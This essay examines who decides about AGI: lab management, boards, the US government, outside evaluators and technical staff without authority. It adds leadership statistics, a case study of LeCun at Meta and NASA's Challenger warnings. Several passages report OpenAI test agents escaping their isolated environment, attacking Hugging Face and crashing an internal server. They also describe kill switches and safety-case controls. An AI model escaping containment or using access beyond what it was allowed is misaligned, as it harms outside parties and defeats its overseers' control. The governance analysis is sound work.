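# Technical experts without leadership positions and decisions about AGI

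## Who makes decisions about AGI, and the terms needed to discuss them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. There is no standard definition. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, define it as AI that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person, while OpenAI describes it as systems "generally smarter than humans". The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

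Most of the people who train AI models, test them and study their failures don't hold leadership positions. Others decide whether to fund a system, deploy it or withdraw it from the market. Technical staff and outside scientists can still affect those decisions by warning, advising, bargaining or going public. NASA's engineers and the physicists of the atomic bomb project faced the question of how well these methods work long before AI labs existed.

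Lazar and Pascal wrote that the choice to build AGI lay with "a few people at very few companies". That description has been incomplete since June 2026, when the US government forced two commercial models off the market.

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or block a decision, which a person holds through a post, a contract or a law. Influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without a given person's or group's action. A researcher with no formal authority can have influence by finding a flaw that stops a launch, while a director may hold a veto for years without influencing a decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it now "sit in different hands", with nothing to connect them.

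### One model, from funding to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. A related model, Mythos 5, uses the same underlying system with fewer safeguards. OpenAI has published more about some of the stages such a model goes through, so its practice is a useful comparison.

A company's chief executive and board approve its largest financial deals. Investors and suppliers can block them by declining to sign, and a researcher can only advise. Anthropic, for example, entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate from The Information cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, and it was preparing to list its shares. Lazar and Pascal argue that once investors have put tens of billions into a company, its priorities will depend on that money, whatever its corporate structure.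 That seems too strong as a general rule, since OpenAI paused training and held back a model in 2026 at some commercial cost, though commitments that run for years do make each later refusal more expensive.

Boards matter here mainly because they choose the chief executive. OpenAI has two, one for a nonprofit and one for the company under it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and on safety and security those directors may consider only the company's mission, not the stockholders' returns. The two boards have nearly the same members, though. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, found in September that only the computer scientist Zico Kolter sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The agreement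 gave OpenAI until late October to name a second such director.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust elects some of the company's directors, and its share grows over time to a majority. Under that design, the trustees help choose who governs the company but do not vote on particular models.

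Outsiders have the least power at the training stage. No US agency has to approve a training run, so the lab's management both approves and blocks runs, mostly under limits the lab has set for itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for slowing down: OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and an unreleased model called Astra seemed close to the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days later. It paused training of its most advanced models again in September, and according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, that pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's management made each of these decisions, including the restarts.

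The internal rules have since tightened. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposed that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk as used in aviation. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November every OpenAI research job that ran AI agents needed an approved safety case, and that a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues would call that switch technical control. They distinguish it from institutional control, which exists only if identifiable people have the information, independence and time to decide that someone should use the switch.

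Labs use their models internally before releasing them, and this internal use gets much less attention than release. According to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, Anthropic's researchers used Fable and Mythos to automate much of their own work on advancing AI, while safeguards in Fable stopped outsiders from doing the same. Management again decides who gets access. The America First Policy Institute estimated that the labs' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier as of early 2026. Internal use can also reveal problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model after it failed in ways that no pre-deployment evaluation had caught.

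This is also where staff without leadership positions come closest to making decisions. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's training and cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and eventually attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's disclosures, reports that on 27 June the company's incident responders connected suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Nobody outside the company can know whether the opposite advice would have ended the tests, but the responders' judgement prevailed on 27 June, and there is no public sign that it ever went to a board.

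Anthropic decided on its own to release Fable. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and internal teams had spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks attacking the model's safeguards. The outside testers could report what they found, but none had a recognised right to hold back the release.

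At OpenAI, a four-member Safety and Security Committee chaired by Kolter does have that right. Under the Delaware terms, it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter described the power more mildly in an interview that SecurityWeek carried, saying "We have the ability to do things like request delays of model releases", and declined to say whether the committee had ever used it. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback.

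The committee does have a veto, and it has used something close to it. Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can use it well. The committee's members are part-time, there is no public evidence that they have dedicated staff, and OpenAI has never published a definition of a "safety and security" decision. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

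Third-party evaluators are organisations outside a lab that test its models or examine its safety practices. They remain advisers even when they work in the lab's offices. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the evaluators' access to unreleased models, source code and training data. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

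The federal government's position is the hardest to state because its written rule differs from its practice. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Because the access period is tied to a planned release, a model used only by a lab's own staff can stay outside the scheme.

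Ten days later, on 12 June, the government turned to export controls. Anthropic received a letter barring any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export-control statute and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel both to treat a model as a controlled item and to treat access to it as an export.

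Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened next. The government allowed a set of US organisations back onto Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the weakness that had alarmed officials. Anthropic disagreed throughout but complied. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent process.

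Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is now voluntary in name only. His best evidence is that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration approved in July. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown. The federal government can therefore block a release in practice, on terms that outsiders cannot read. Other public authorities also have some leverage; California, for example, sued OpenAI in November over its safety record.

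### Three kinds of knowledge

In these episodes, "expert" refers to several kinds of people. Some know how to build the systems, such as how to train a model or make a filter that catches dangerous requests. Technical expertise is this kind of knowledge, gained by building, testing or studying the technology itself, rather than knowledge of law, economics or management.

Building such systems does not automatically teach people how they may fail in the long run. OpenAI's engineers had full access to their systems and saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. There is even less evidence about failures further in the future. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment (whether a model's aims match its developers'), put the risk that AI kills all humans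 within a decade above ten per cent. His estimate deserves attention because he has studied the problem closely. But there is no series of past cases for checking the accuracy of such estimates, whereas an engineer who predicts that a part will crack can usually point to other parts that did.

Knowing how to govern is another kind of expertise. Skill at training models does not help determine whether an American company is exporting something when a user abroad types a question into a model that never leaves an American server. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) shows that rules for shipping goods and technical data across borders fit awkwardly with a service that anyone can call from anywhere.

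People with authority over AI can also lack technical knowledge. Officials treated the bypass of Fable's safeguards as urgent. The model had produced one working attack, and Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. If the result is right, people with the authority to recall a model lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether this one was more dangerous than its rivals.

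### Why influence is hard to measure

Judging whether an expert influenced a decision requires estimating what would have been decided without the expert. A decision that matches an expert's advice may have had another cause.

A May draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed version allows 30. The limit moved 60 of the 76 days between the two positions, or about four fifths of the way to what those officials wanted. That fraction doesn't measure their influence, because the order opens with a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, and an administration with that view might have cut the 90 days without any lobbying.

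The withdrawal of Fable has too many possible causes to credit to one person. A researcher at Amazon found the bypass, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took it to officials. Even if this led to the withdrawal, the credit does not belong to the researcher alone, because without Jassy the finding might never have reached anyone who could act. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report of another possible cause, officials' fear that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised that concern with it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* could not rule out plain hostility towards a company that the administration disliked.

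Something similar happened in September, when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that the company did so because its researchers had voiced concerns. People without formal authority may well have swayed this decision, but any of three other circumstances might have produced the same delay: OpenAI had paused training the week before, Altman was already calling for an industry slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet the president the day after the announcement.

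The evidence is better when someone stated the original plan before the intervention, or at least did so afterwards against their own interest. For example, when OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, Altman called it bad news and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch until the government asked for a limited one, so the original plan, the request and the change are all on record.

Technical staff seldom leave a record like that. Kolter testified that, besides the two formal requests, his committee's questions and requests for more data had delayed models "many other times". A count of formal requests would miss those delays, as well as any release that managers dropped because they expected the committee to object.

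## How often technical experts hold the top posts, and what keeps them out

Scientists and engineers run about half of the leading AI labs. They are much less common in the legislatures and ministries that oversee those labs, at least in the US and Europe. These counts depend on who qualifies as an expert, so it helps to look at each person's training and work history separately.

### The labs

| Lab | Head | Training | Earlier work |
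|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Left Stanford, where he studied computer science | Start-up founder and investor |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, co-founder | Doctorate in physics | AI researcher at Baidu, Google and OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Doctorate in computer science | AI researcher, 13 years at DeepMind |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Alexandr Wang | Left MIT after a year | Founder of a data-labelling company |
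| Microsoft AI | Mustafa Suleyman | Left Oxford without a degree | Co-founder of DeepMind, outside research |
| xAI | Elon Musk, founder | Bachelor's degrees in physics and economics | Head of Tesla and SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | Master's degree in engineering | Ran a quantitative hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, founder | Doctorate in computer science | AI researcher |

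Amodei, Kavukcuoglu and Yang all published AI research before they ran a company or a large lab. Liang is a borderline case. He trained as an engineer and made his money in finance, but his name appears on DeepSeek's research papers. That makes three or four technical experts out of eight, and the rest reached their positions by founding companies or investing in them.

Wang is probably the clearest example of a lab head from outside research. According to a Financial Times profile that Exame's *Novo CEO da Meta?* (2026) summarises, he had never worked directly on training a model when Meta hired him. He did have some familiarity with the technology through his company, Scale AI, which prepared training data for other developers. Infobae's *Quién es Alexandr Wang, el joven prodigio de IA en Meta* (2026) quotes Mike Volpi praising Wang's technical ability, but this is weak evidence because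 Volpi was one of Scale AI's first investors.

In August 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, stepped down as its head and became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A technical expert still runs the lab, since his successor, Kavukcuoglu, started its deep learning team, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. But Kavukcuoglu reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). The chief executives of Meta and Microsoft also oversee their companies' labs and control the budgets. An expert who runs such a lab still needs someone else's agreement on the largest decisions.

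### Legislators

The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) lists the occupations of members of the US Congress at the start of 2025. Of the 541 members, including non-voting delegates, ten were engineers, two were physicists, two were chemists and one was a geologist, which is 2.8 per cent in total. Adding the 20 physicians raises the share to 6.5 per cent. By comparison, 187 members, more than a third, had law degrees.

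The Congressional Research Service found nine engineers in the House of Representatives. The U.S. House of Representatives Library's *Engineers in the United States House of Representatives* (2025) lists 21 because it uses a looser definition, counting anyone with an engineering degree, whatever they did afterwards. With the Library's figure, engineers and physical scientists come to at most 27 members, or 5 per cent. Very few of them have technical expertise in AI. One who does is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, who chaired the House's task force on the subject.

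The November 2026 elections will change these numbers in January, though perhaps less than the headlines suggested. 314 Action, which recruits and funds Democratic candidates with scientific backgrounds, backed 17 House candidates, 14 of whom won, according to Political Wire's *The Blue Tsunami Swept Doctors and Scientists Into Office* (2026). Most of the best-known winners practise or studied medicine. KJZZ's *It was a big night for doctors to win seats in Congress* (2026) reports that the group spent more than $30 million on dozens of state and federal candidates, 48 of them physicians. The Senate gained two Democratic physicians and lost two Republican ones, so it will still have four.

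Winners from other fields included a microbiologist from Georgia and a mathematician from Illinois (Haupt, 2026, *Meet the Doctors and Scientists Who Won in the Midterms*). People like these may well read a technical report more critically than a lawyer would. But a paediatrician in the Senate has no particular knowledge of how a language model fails, and the number of "doctors and scientists" elected is weak evidence of whether Congress understands AI.

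### Ministries and space agencies

The next table lists recent officials with a leading role in AI policy, and then the two most recent permanent heads of each of four space agencies.

| Body | Head | Training and earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Science and Technology Policy | Michael Kratsios, from 2025 | Politics degree; finance, then Scale AI |
| White House AI adviser | David Sacks, from 2025 | Economics and law degrees; founder and investor |
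| UK science and technology department | Liz Kendall, from 2025 | History degree; charities and politics |
| European Commission, technology portfolio | Henna Virkkunen, from 2024 | Journalism degree; politics |
| EU AI Office | Lucilla Sioli, from 2024 | Doctorate in economics; Commission official |
| China's science and technology ministry | Yin Hejun, from 2023 | Electronics researcher |
| NASA | Bill Nelson, 2021–25 | Law degree; senator |
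| NASA | Jared Isaacman, from 2025 | Aeronautics degree; payments founder and pilot |
| European Space Agency (ESA) | Jan Wörner, 2015–21 | Civil engineer and professor |
| ESA | Josef Aschbacher, from 2021 | Scientist in satellite observation |
| India's space agency (ISRO) | S. Somanath, 2022–25 | Rocket engineer |
| ISRO | V. Narayanan, from 2025 | Rocket propulsion engineer |
| China's space agency | Zhang Kejian, 2018–25 | Career in nuclear weapons research |
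| China's space agency | Shan Zhongde, from 2025 | Manufacturing engineer |

Of the six people in AI policy, only Yin made a career in science or engineering. Yin is one minister, and China spreads AI policy over several bodies, so this is weak evidence about China. The pattern is clearer at the space agencies, where all six heads outside NASA were scientists or engineers by profession and neither of NASA's was. But Michael Griffin, who ran NASA from 2005 to 2009, had a doctorate in aerospace engineering.

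By contrast, *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) argues that the bodies set up to advise the US government on AI have too many technologists. On the National AI Advisory Committee, 22 of 26 members, or 85 per cent, were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Mittelsteadt classed every member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or an official from a technical agency. He is a computer scientist himself, and he thinks this leads to bad policy. His example is a task force on shared computing resources, for which Congress required technical experts. Its 104-page report had only two paragraphs on whether a shortage of computing power was really keeping researchers out, which is a question for economists.

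His figures are compatible with the ones above for two reasons. He counts executives together with researchers, and by that standard Altman and Wang would be technologists too. He also concedes that the bodies he counted had little direct authority. They gave advice, mostly to lawyers and career politicians.

The count also dates from August 2023, and since then the US government has begun to decide which models companies may release. His sample did not include the offices behind that change, chiefly the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. Repeating the count with today's advisory committees would therefore miss most of the federal power over AI.

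### Technical people in general, or people who study long-run risk

Congress and Western ministries are short of technical people of every kind. People who can train a model are about as rare there as people who study how AI might escape human control.

The labs, by contrast, have many technical people among their leaders. Scientific training evidently doesn't settle what a leader thinks about long-run risk, though, and worry about it is common among lab leaders whatever their training. Wang, who has no research background, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint. He also said that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, as The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* reports. LeCun, one of the most eminent scientists in the field, regards language models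 as a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

Few people in the labs' top posts have mainly studied how AI fails. Amodei is a partial exception. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, though he is better known for building large models. Other safety researchers, such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic and Zico Kolter at OpenAI, tend to lead teams or sit on committees. This is more an impression than a finding, since there are only eight labs to look at. But it suggests that putting more scientists in charge is a different proposal from putting more safety researchers in charge, and that the labs have already gone some way towards the first.

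### Experts who would rather not lead

Some experts don't hold top posts because they don't want them. Goodall argues in *A Theory of Expert Leadership* (2012) that a scientist who completes a management course gains little status from it, and that colleagues may even think less of them. More money won't necessarily help, because many experts chose their work out of curiosity. The courses themselves can also put experts off. When the Nobel Prize winner Paul Nurse took over the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, he took one that he found too long and too general.

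Goodall proposes a theory here but does not measure how many experts feel this way. Allen and Katz did in an older survey, *The Dual Ladder* (1986), which asked nearly 1,500 engineers and scientists in nine US organisations what kind of career they would prefer. Almost half wanted more interesting projects, with or without a promotion. About a third wanted to go into management, and roughly a fifth to rise through a separate series of technical grades.

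The survey is forty years old, and most of the respondents were far from becoming chief executives. Even so, if a third of technical staff want to manage, there are far more willing candidates than posts, so reluctance alone can't explain why an organisation has no experts at the top.

The technical grades in that survey are what the title calls the second ladder. A company with only one ladder must make its best engineers into managers to pay them more, and may lose a good engineer that way. With two, an engineer can rise to "principal engineer" or "fellow" and earn as much as a director without managing anybody. But a director normally has a budget and decides whom to hire, while a fellow has a reputation and perhaps a seat in the meeting. The second ladder helps both the company and the engineer, but it also takes some of the most able technical people off the path to formal authority.

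Chief scientist is often the highest technical post. Hassabis took that title at Alphabet when he gave up daily management, saying that he wanted time for long-term strategy and scientific work. He may have had other reasons, since *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) places the change after model delays and a string of departures. An executive who had lost some support would probably give the same public reason as one who was tired of managing, so statements like this are poor evidence of what experts want.

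US scientists seem increasingly willing to run for political office. Eos reported that more of them ran for state and federal office in 2026 than ever before, and that 314 Action received nearly three times as many applications as usual. Much of the increase came from anger at the Trump administration's science and health policies, so fewer scientists may run once that anger fades.

### How organisations choose among the willing

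Large American companies once promoted more people with technical degrees. Goodall cites Carola Frydman's study of 708 executives, the three best-paid at each of fifty large US corporations between 1936 and 2003. Business degrees became more common from the 1970s, and technical degrees fell sharply in the 1990s. However, Frydman counted law as a technical subject, so some of the decline may reflect fewer lawyers. The shift away from technical experts has gone further in hospitals. Goodall reports that doctors used to run them, but by 2009 only 4 per cent of US hospitals had a medically trained head. She expected technical degrees to have remained more common in Silicon Valley, and the record of the AI labs fits that.

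The best evidence on promotion suggests that organisations overvalue technical skill when they promote people. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) used records from 131 US firms to compare how much sales workers sold before they became managers with how much their subordinates sold afterwards. The firms tended to promote their best sellers, yet a manager who had sold twice as much before promotion was associated with a fall of about 7.5 per cent in subordinates' performance. People who had often shared sales with colleagues made better managers, but the firms gave that little weight.

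If labs behave like those firms, excellent engineers will have little trouble getting a first management job, but some of them will manage badly. Their superiors may then decide that technical people in general are bad managers, when the mistake was choosing them for the wrong skill. Benson and colleagues also found that firms relied less on sales figures when the management job carried more responsibility. That is sensible, but it means that technical excellence probably counts for least near the top. Selling and engineering differ too much to assume that the effect is the same size in labs.

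When people have no track records to judge by, they may follow whoever talks most. In *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) put 256 students into 33 small groups to work through a computer simulation without an appointed leader. The students then named the people who had led. The researchers measured how long each student had spoken, regardless of what they said. Students who spoke longer received more nominations, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence, personality and gender.

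It's hard to know how far this applies to a company, because the students worked together only briefly, while colleagues who share an office for years learn who is usually right. Part of the effect may also come from groups letting someone talk more because they already treat that person as their leader. Still, some meetings where people make decisions about AI also bring together people from different departments who barely know one another's work.

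Confidence works in a similar way. *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies comparing how good people thought they were at a task with how good they were. People who overrated themselves gained more status in their groups, because others often mistook their confident manner for competence.

AI experts can often give only wide ranges when they estimate what future systems will do, and an honest researcher who is asked whether a model is safe will often have to say that nobody knows. A rival who gives a plain yes may sound like the better expert. These experiments don't establish that experts lose out overall, because none of them compared technical people with others, and experts can be overconfident too. But they give a reason to expect that the experts who rise will be those who sound more certain, and their opinions may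 not be typical of the field.

### Elections, appointments and government pay

In politics, candidates must first win a primary. The Scientist (2018) reported that of nearly 50 Democrats with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who sought a House seat that year, 30 lost in the primaries. Most people who enter a contested primary lose it, so this figure is little evidence of bias against scientists without the failure rate of comparable lawyers. The 2026 result of 14 wins out of 17 is also weak evidence that scientists have an advantage, because 314 Action chooses whom to support and it was a very good year for Democrats.

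The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June 2026 was the closest thing to an electoral test of an AI expert. Alex Bores, a state legislator with a graduate degree in computer science, had sponsored New York's law on AI transparency and made AI safety central to his campaign. He lost to Micah Lasher by 35 per cent to 39. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, a group funded by AI investors and executives spent more than $8 million against him, while groups that favour AI regulation spent more than twice that supporting him.

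So Bores did not lose for lack of money from his own side. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had also spent his career in public posts where people tend to gain such supporters. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* reports that another candidate, the software engineer Chris Diep, got less than one per cent. While a researcher spends years learning to build AI, a future rival is meeting party officials, and that may matter more than what voters think about scientists. Bores, who had both technical experience and party contacts, came within about four points of winning.

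Governments choose the heads of all four space agencies, so political appointment by itself doesn't keep engineers out. Engineers' chances depend on whom the politicians consider. India's government has usually promoted ISRO's chair from within the agency, whose senior staff are engineers. A US president can nominate anyone the Senate will confirm, and may prefer an old colleague from Congress, like Nelson, or a wealthy enthusiast, like Isaacman.

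Below the level of political appointees, pay becomes a serious obstacle. The main US federal pay scale capped salaries at $195,200 in 2025. That year Meta was offering some AI researchers as much as $100 million, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Few researchers get offers like that, and some would take a large pay cut for a job they thought important. But the gap probably affects who goes into government as well as how many, since a founder who is already rich can accept a government salary more easily than a mid-career researcher can.

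The need for security clearance further reduces the number of eligible experts, because the US generally grants it only to citizens. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which looked at authors from a leading AI conference in 2022, found that only about 37 per cent of the top researchers working in the US had taken their first degree there. Many of the others have become or will become citizens, and plenty of government work on AI needs no clearance. But for posts that deal with cyberattacks or weapons, a large share of the available experts are ineligible. Mittelsteadt, who objects to putting technologists in charge, still agrees that the government is short of technical staff. He cites a survey in which 87 per cent of government leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources.

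### Founders, investors and control of capital

Training a frontier model costs so much that whoever supplies the money can choose who leads. Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, gave an unusually open account of such a choice on a podcast in October 2026 (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). After Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, Zuckerberg called Wang for advice, and they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang wrote him a long memo, explaining that in Zuckerberg's position he would build a small team of exceptional people and be ready to start again from nothing.

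In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, and Wang joined Meta as part of the deal. Zuckerberg wanted somebody who could persuade the best researchers to leave rival labs, a skill that years of research don't necessarily teach. According to Infobae's summary, the Financial Times described Wang's appointment as a bet on an operator over an established scientist.

Goodall discusses how people who hire often choose candidates who resemble themselves, which may also have influenced Zuckerberg's choice of Wang. Studies of company boards have found that powerful chief executives end up with directors of similar background. Zuckerberg and Wang both left a famous university to start a company. One appointment can't prove that this similarity influenced the choice, but a founder who controls the votes doesn't have to consider anyone else's idea of a good leader.

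Control of capital keeps experts from leading existing companies more than it keeps them from leading at all. Hassabis, Amodei, Yang and Liang all became heads of labs by founding them, Hassabis in 2010. In the table of eight labs, Kavukcuoglu is the only researcher who reached the top by promotion. Boards seldom appoint a famous scientist, but investors will back one. According to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), LeCun's new company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. That was a huge sum for a company less than three months old, but Meta expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on capital projects that year. Scientists who found a lab also take on investors, who may later want things that the scientists do not.

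### Yann LeCun at Meta in 2025

In LeCun's last year at Meta, the company put him, a great scientist, under a 28-year-old with no research experience. The story is often told, but it is a less simple case of an excluded expert than it sounds.

Yann LeCun helped develop the neural networks that modern AI rests on, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work. At one point in the 1990s, his system for reading handwriting processed between 10 and 20 per cent of all cheques in the US, according to Fortune (2025). Meta, then called Facebook, hired him in 2013 to found its AI research lab. He directed it until 2018, when he became chief AI scientist, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*. That change moved him from the management ladder to the top of the technical one.

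He seems to have been glad to move. 1001rss' *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager* quotes him from January 2026: "I kind of hated being a director." He called himself a visionary and a scientist who was no good at managing careers. But moving to the new post meant that other people decided what Meta built. The Decoder reports that LeCun told the Financial Times he'd had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama. His researchers had produced new ideas that he thought the product teams should have used, but the teams preferred what was safe and proven.

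Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. LeCun said that the team had "fudged" the published results a little by using different versions of the model for different tests. By his account, Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun had not run that project, but the reorganisation that summer moved him from reporting to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, to reporting to Wang.

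LeCun conceded that Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know, but said Wang had no experience of how research works or of what would attract or repel a researcher. He added that nobody tells a researcher like him what to do, though Wang may have given him few orders. LeCun's deeper disagreement with Meta was over what to build. The company was putting its money into language models, while he wanted systems that learn from video how the physical world works. He thought language models would never lead to superintelligence, and believed some people at Meta would have liked him to stop saying so in public. On 18 November he confirmed that he was leaving after 12 years (Fortune, 2025).

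Zuckerberg's control of the company mattered because he could reorganise the labs without persuading LeCun or anybody else. But LeCun had given up the directorship seven years earlier, when Wang was an outsider with a two-year-old company. A chief scientist who had wanted more power would also probably not have kept it while opposing the technology his employer was spending billions on. An equally famous scientist who believed in language models might have fared differently under Zuckerberg, since Meta was recruiting such researchers at enormous expense.

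It is also unclear whether Meta lost by ignoring LeCun's technical advice. Wang's first models trailed those of competitors, and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, warned him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". In October 2026 the lab released Muse Wonder, the first of its models that Meta calls frontier-class, and the company's shares rose. The following month an AI built on a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859. LeCun's "dead end" claim was about superintelligence, so neither event refutes it, but both make it harder to defend.

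LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, pursues the approach he had argued for at Meta. He no longer answered to Zuckerberg and could have taken any post at the new company. He became executive chairman and left the chief executive job to a former colleague, Alex LeBrun, saying he was too disorganised and too old for it.

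## How engineers' warnings fail to reach or move managers: four NASA cases

LeCun disagreed with Meta about what to build, and it may take years to learn whether he was right. NASA's engineers have usually warned about something narrower, such as one part on one flight. Investigators could later question the people involved and publish their findings. Few organisations have left such a detailed record of what happens to a technical warning between the engineer who raises it and the manager who decides.

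### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. At ignition, the pressure inside made the steel casing bulge, which opened the joint slightly. The O-rings had to expand to fill the gap within a fraction of a second, but rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold.

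Thiokol's engineers saw gas damage to an O-ring as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, gas got past the first ring and left thick soot behind it. That July, Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's specialists on the joint the rings sealed, wrote to its vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, warning of "a catastrophe of the highest order" unless the company put a dedicated team on the problem. Thiokol formed a team, but Boisjoly complained that it couldn't get the people and parts it needed.

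On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site in Florida to fall well below freezing overnight. That evening, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with managers at the launch site and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which ran the booster project for NASA. The engineers expected the joints to be at about 29°F (−2°C) by launch. Lund presented their conclusion that the shuttle should not launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the joints on the January 1985 flight.

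Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, argued that the evidence on temperature looked inconclusive, because Thiokol had never asked for a temperature limit before and gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). George Hardy, another Marshall official, said that the advice appalled him but that he would not launch against it.

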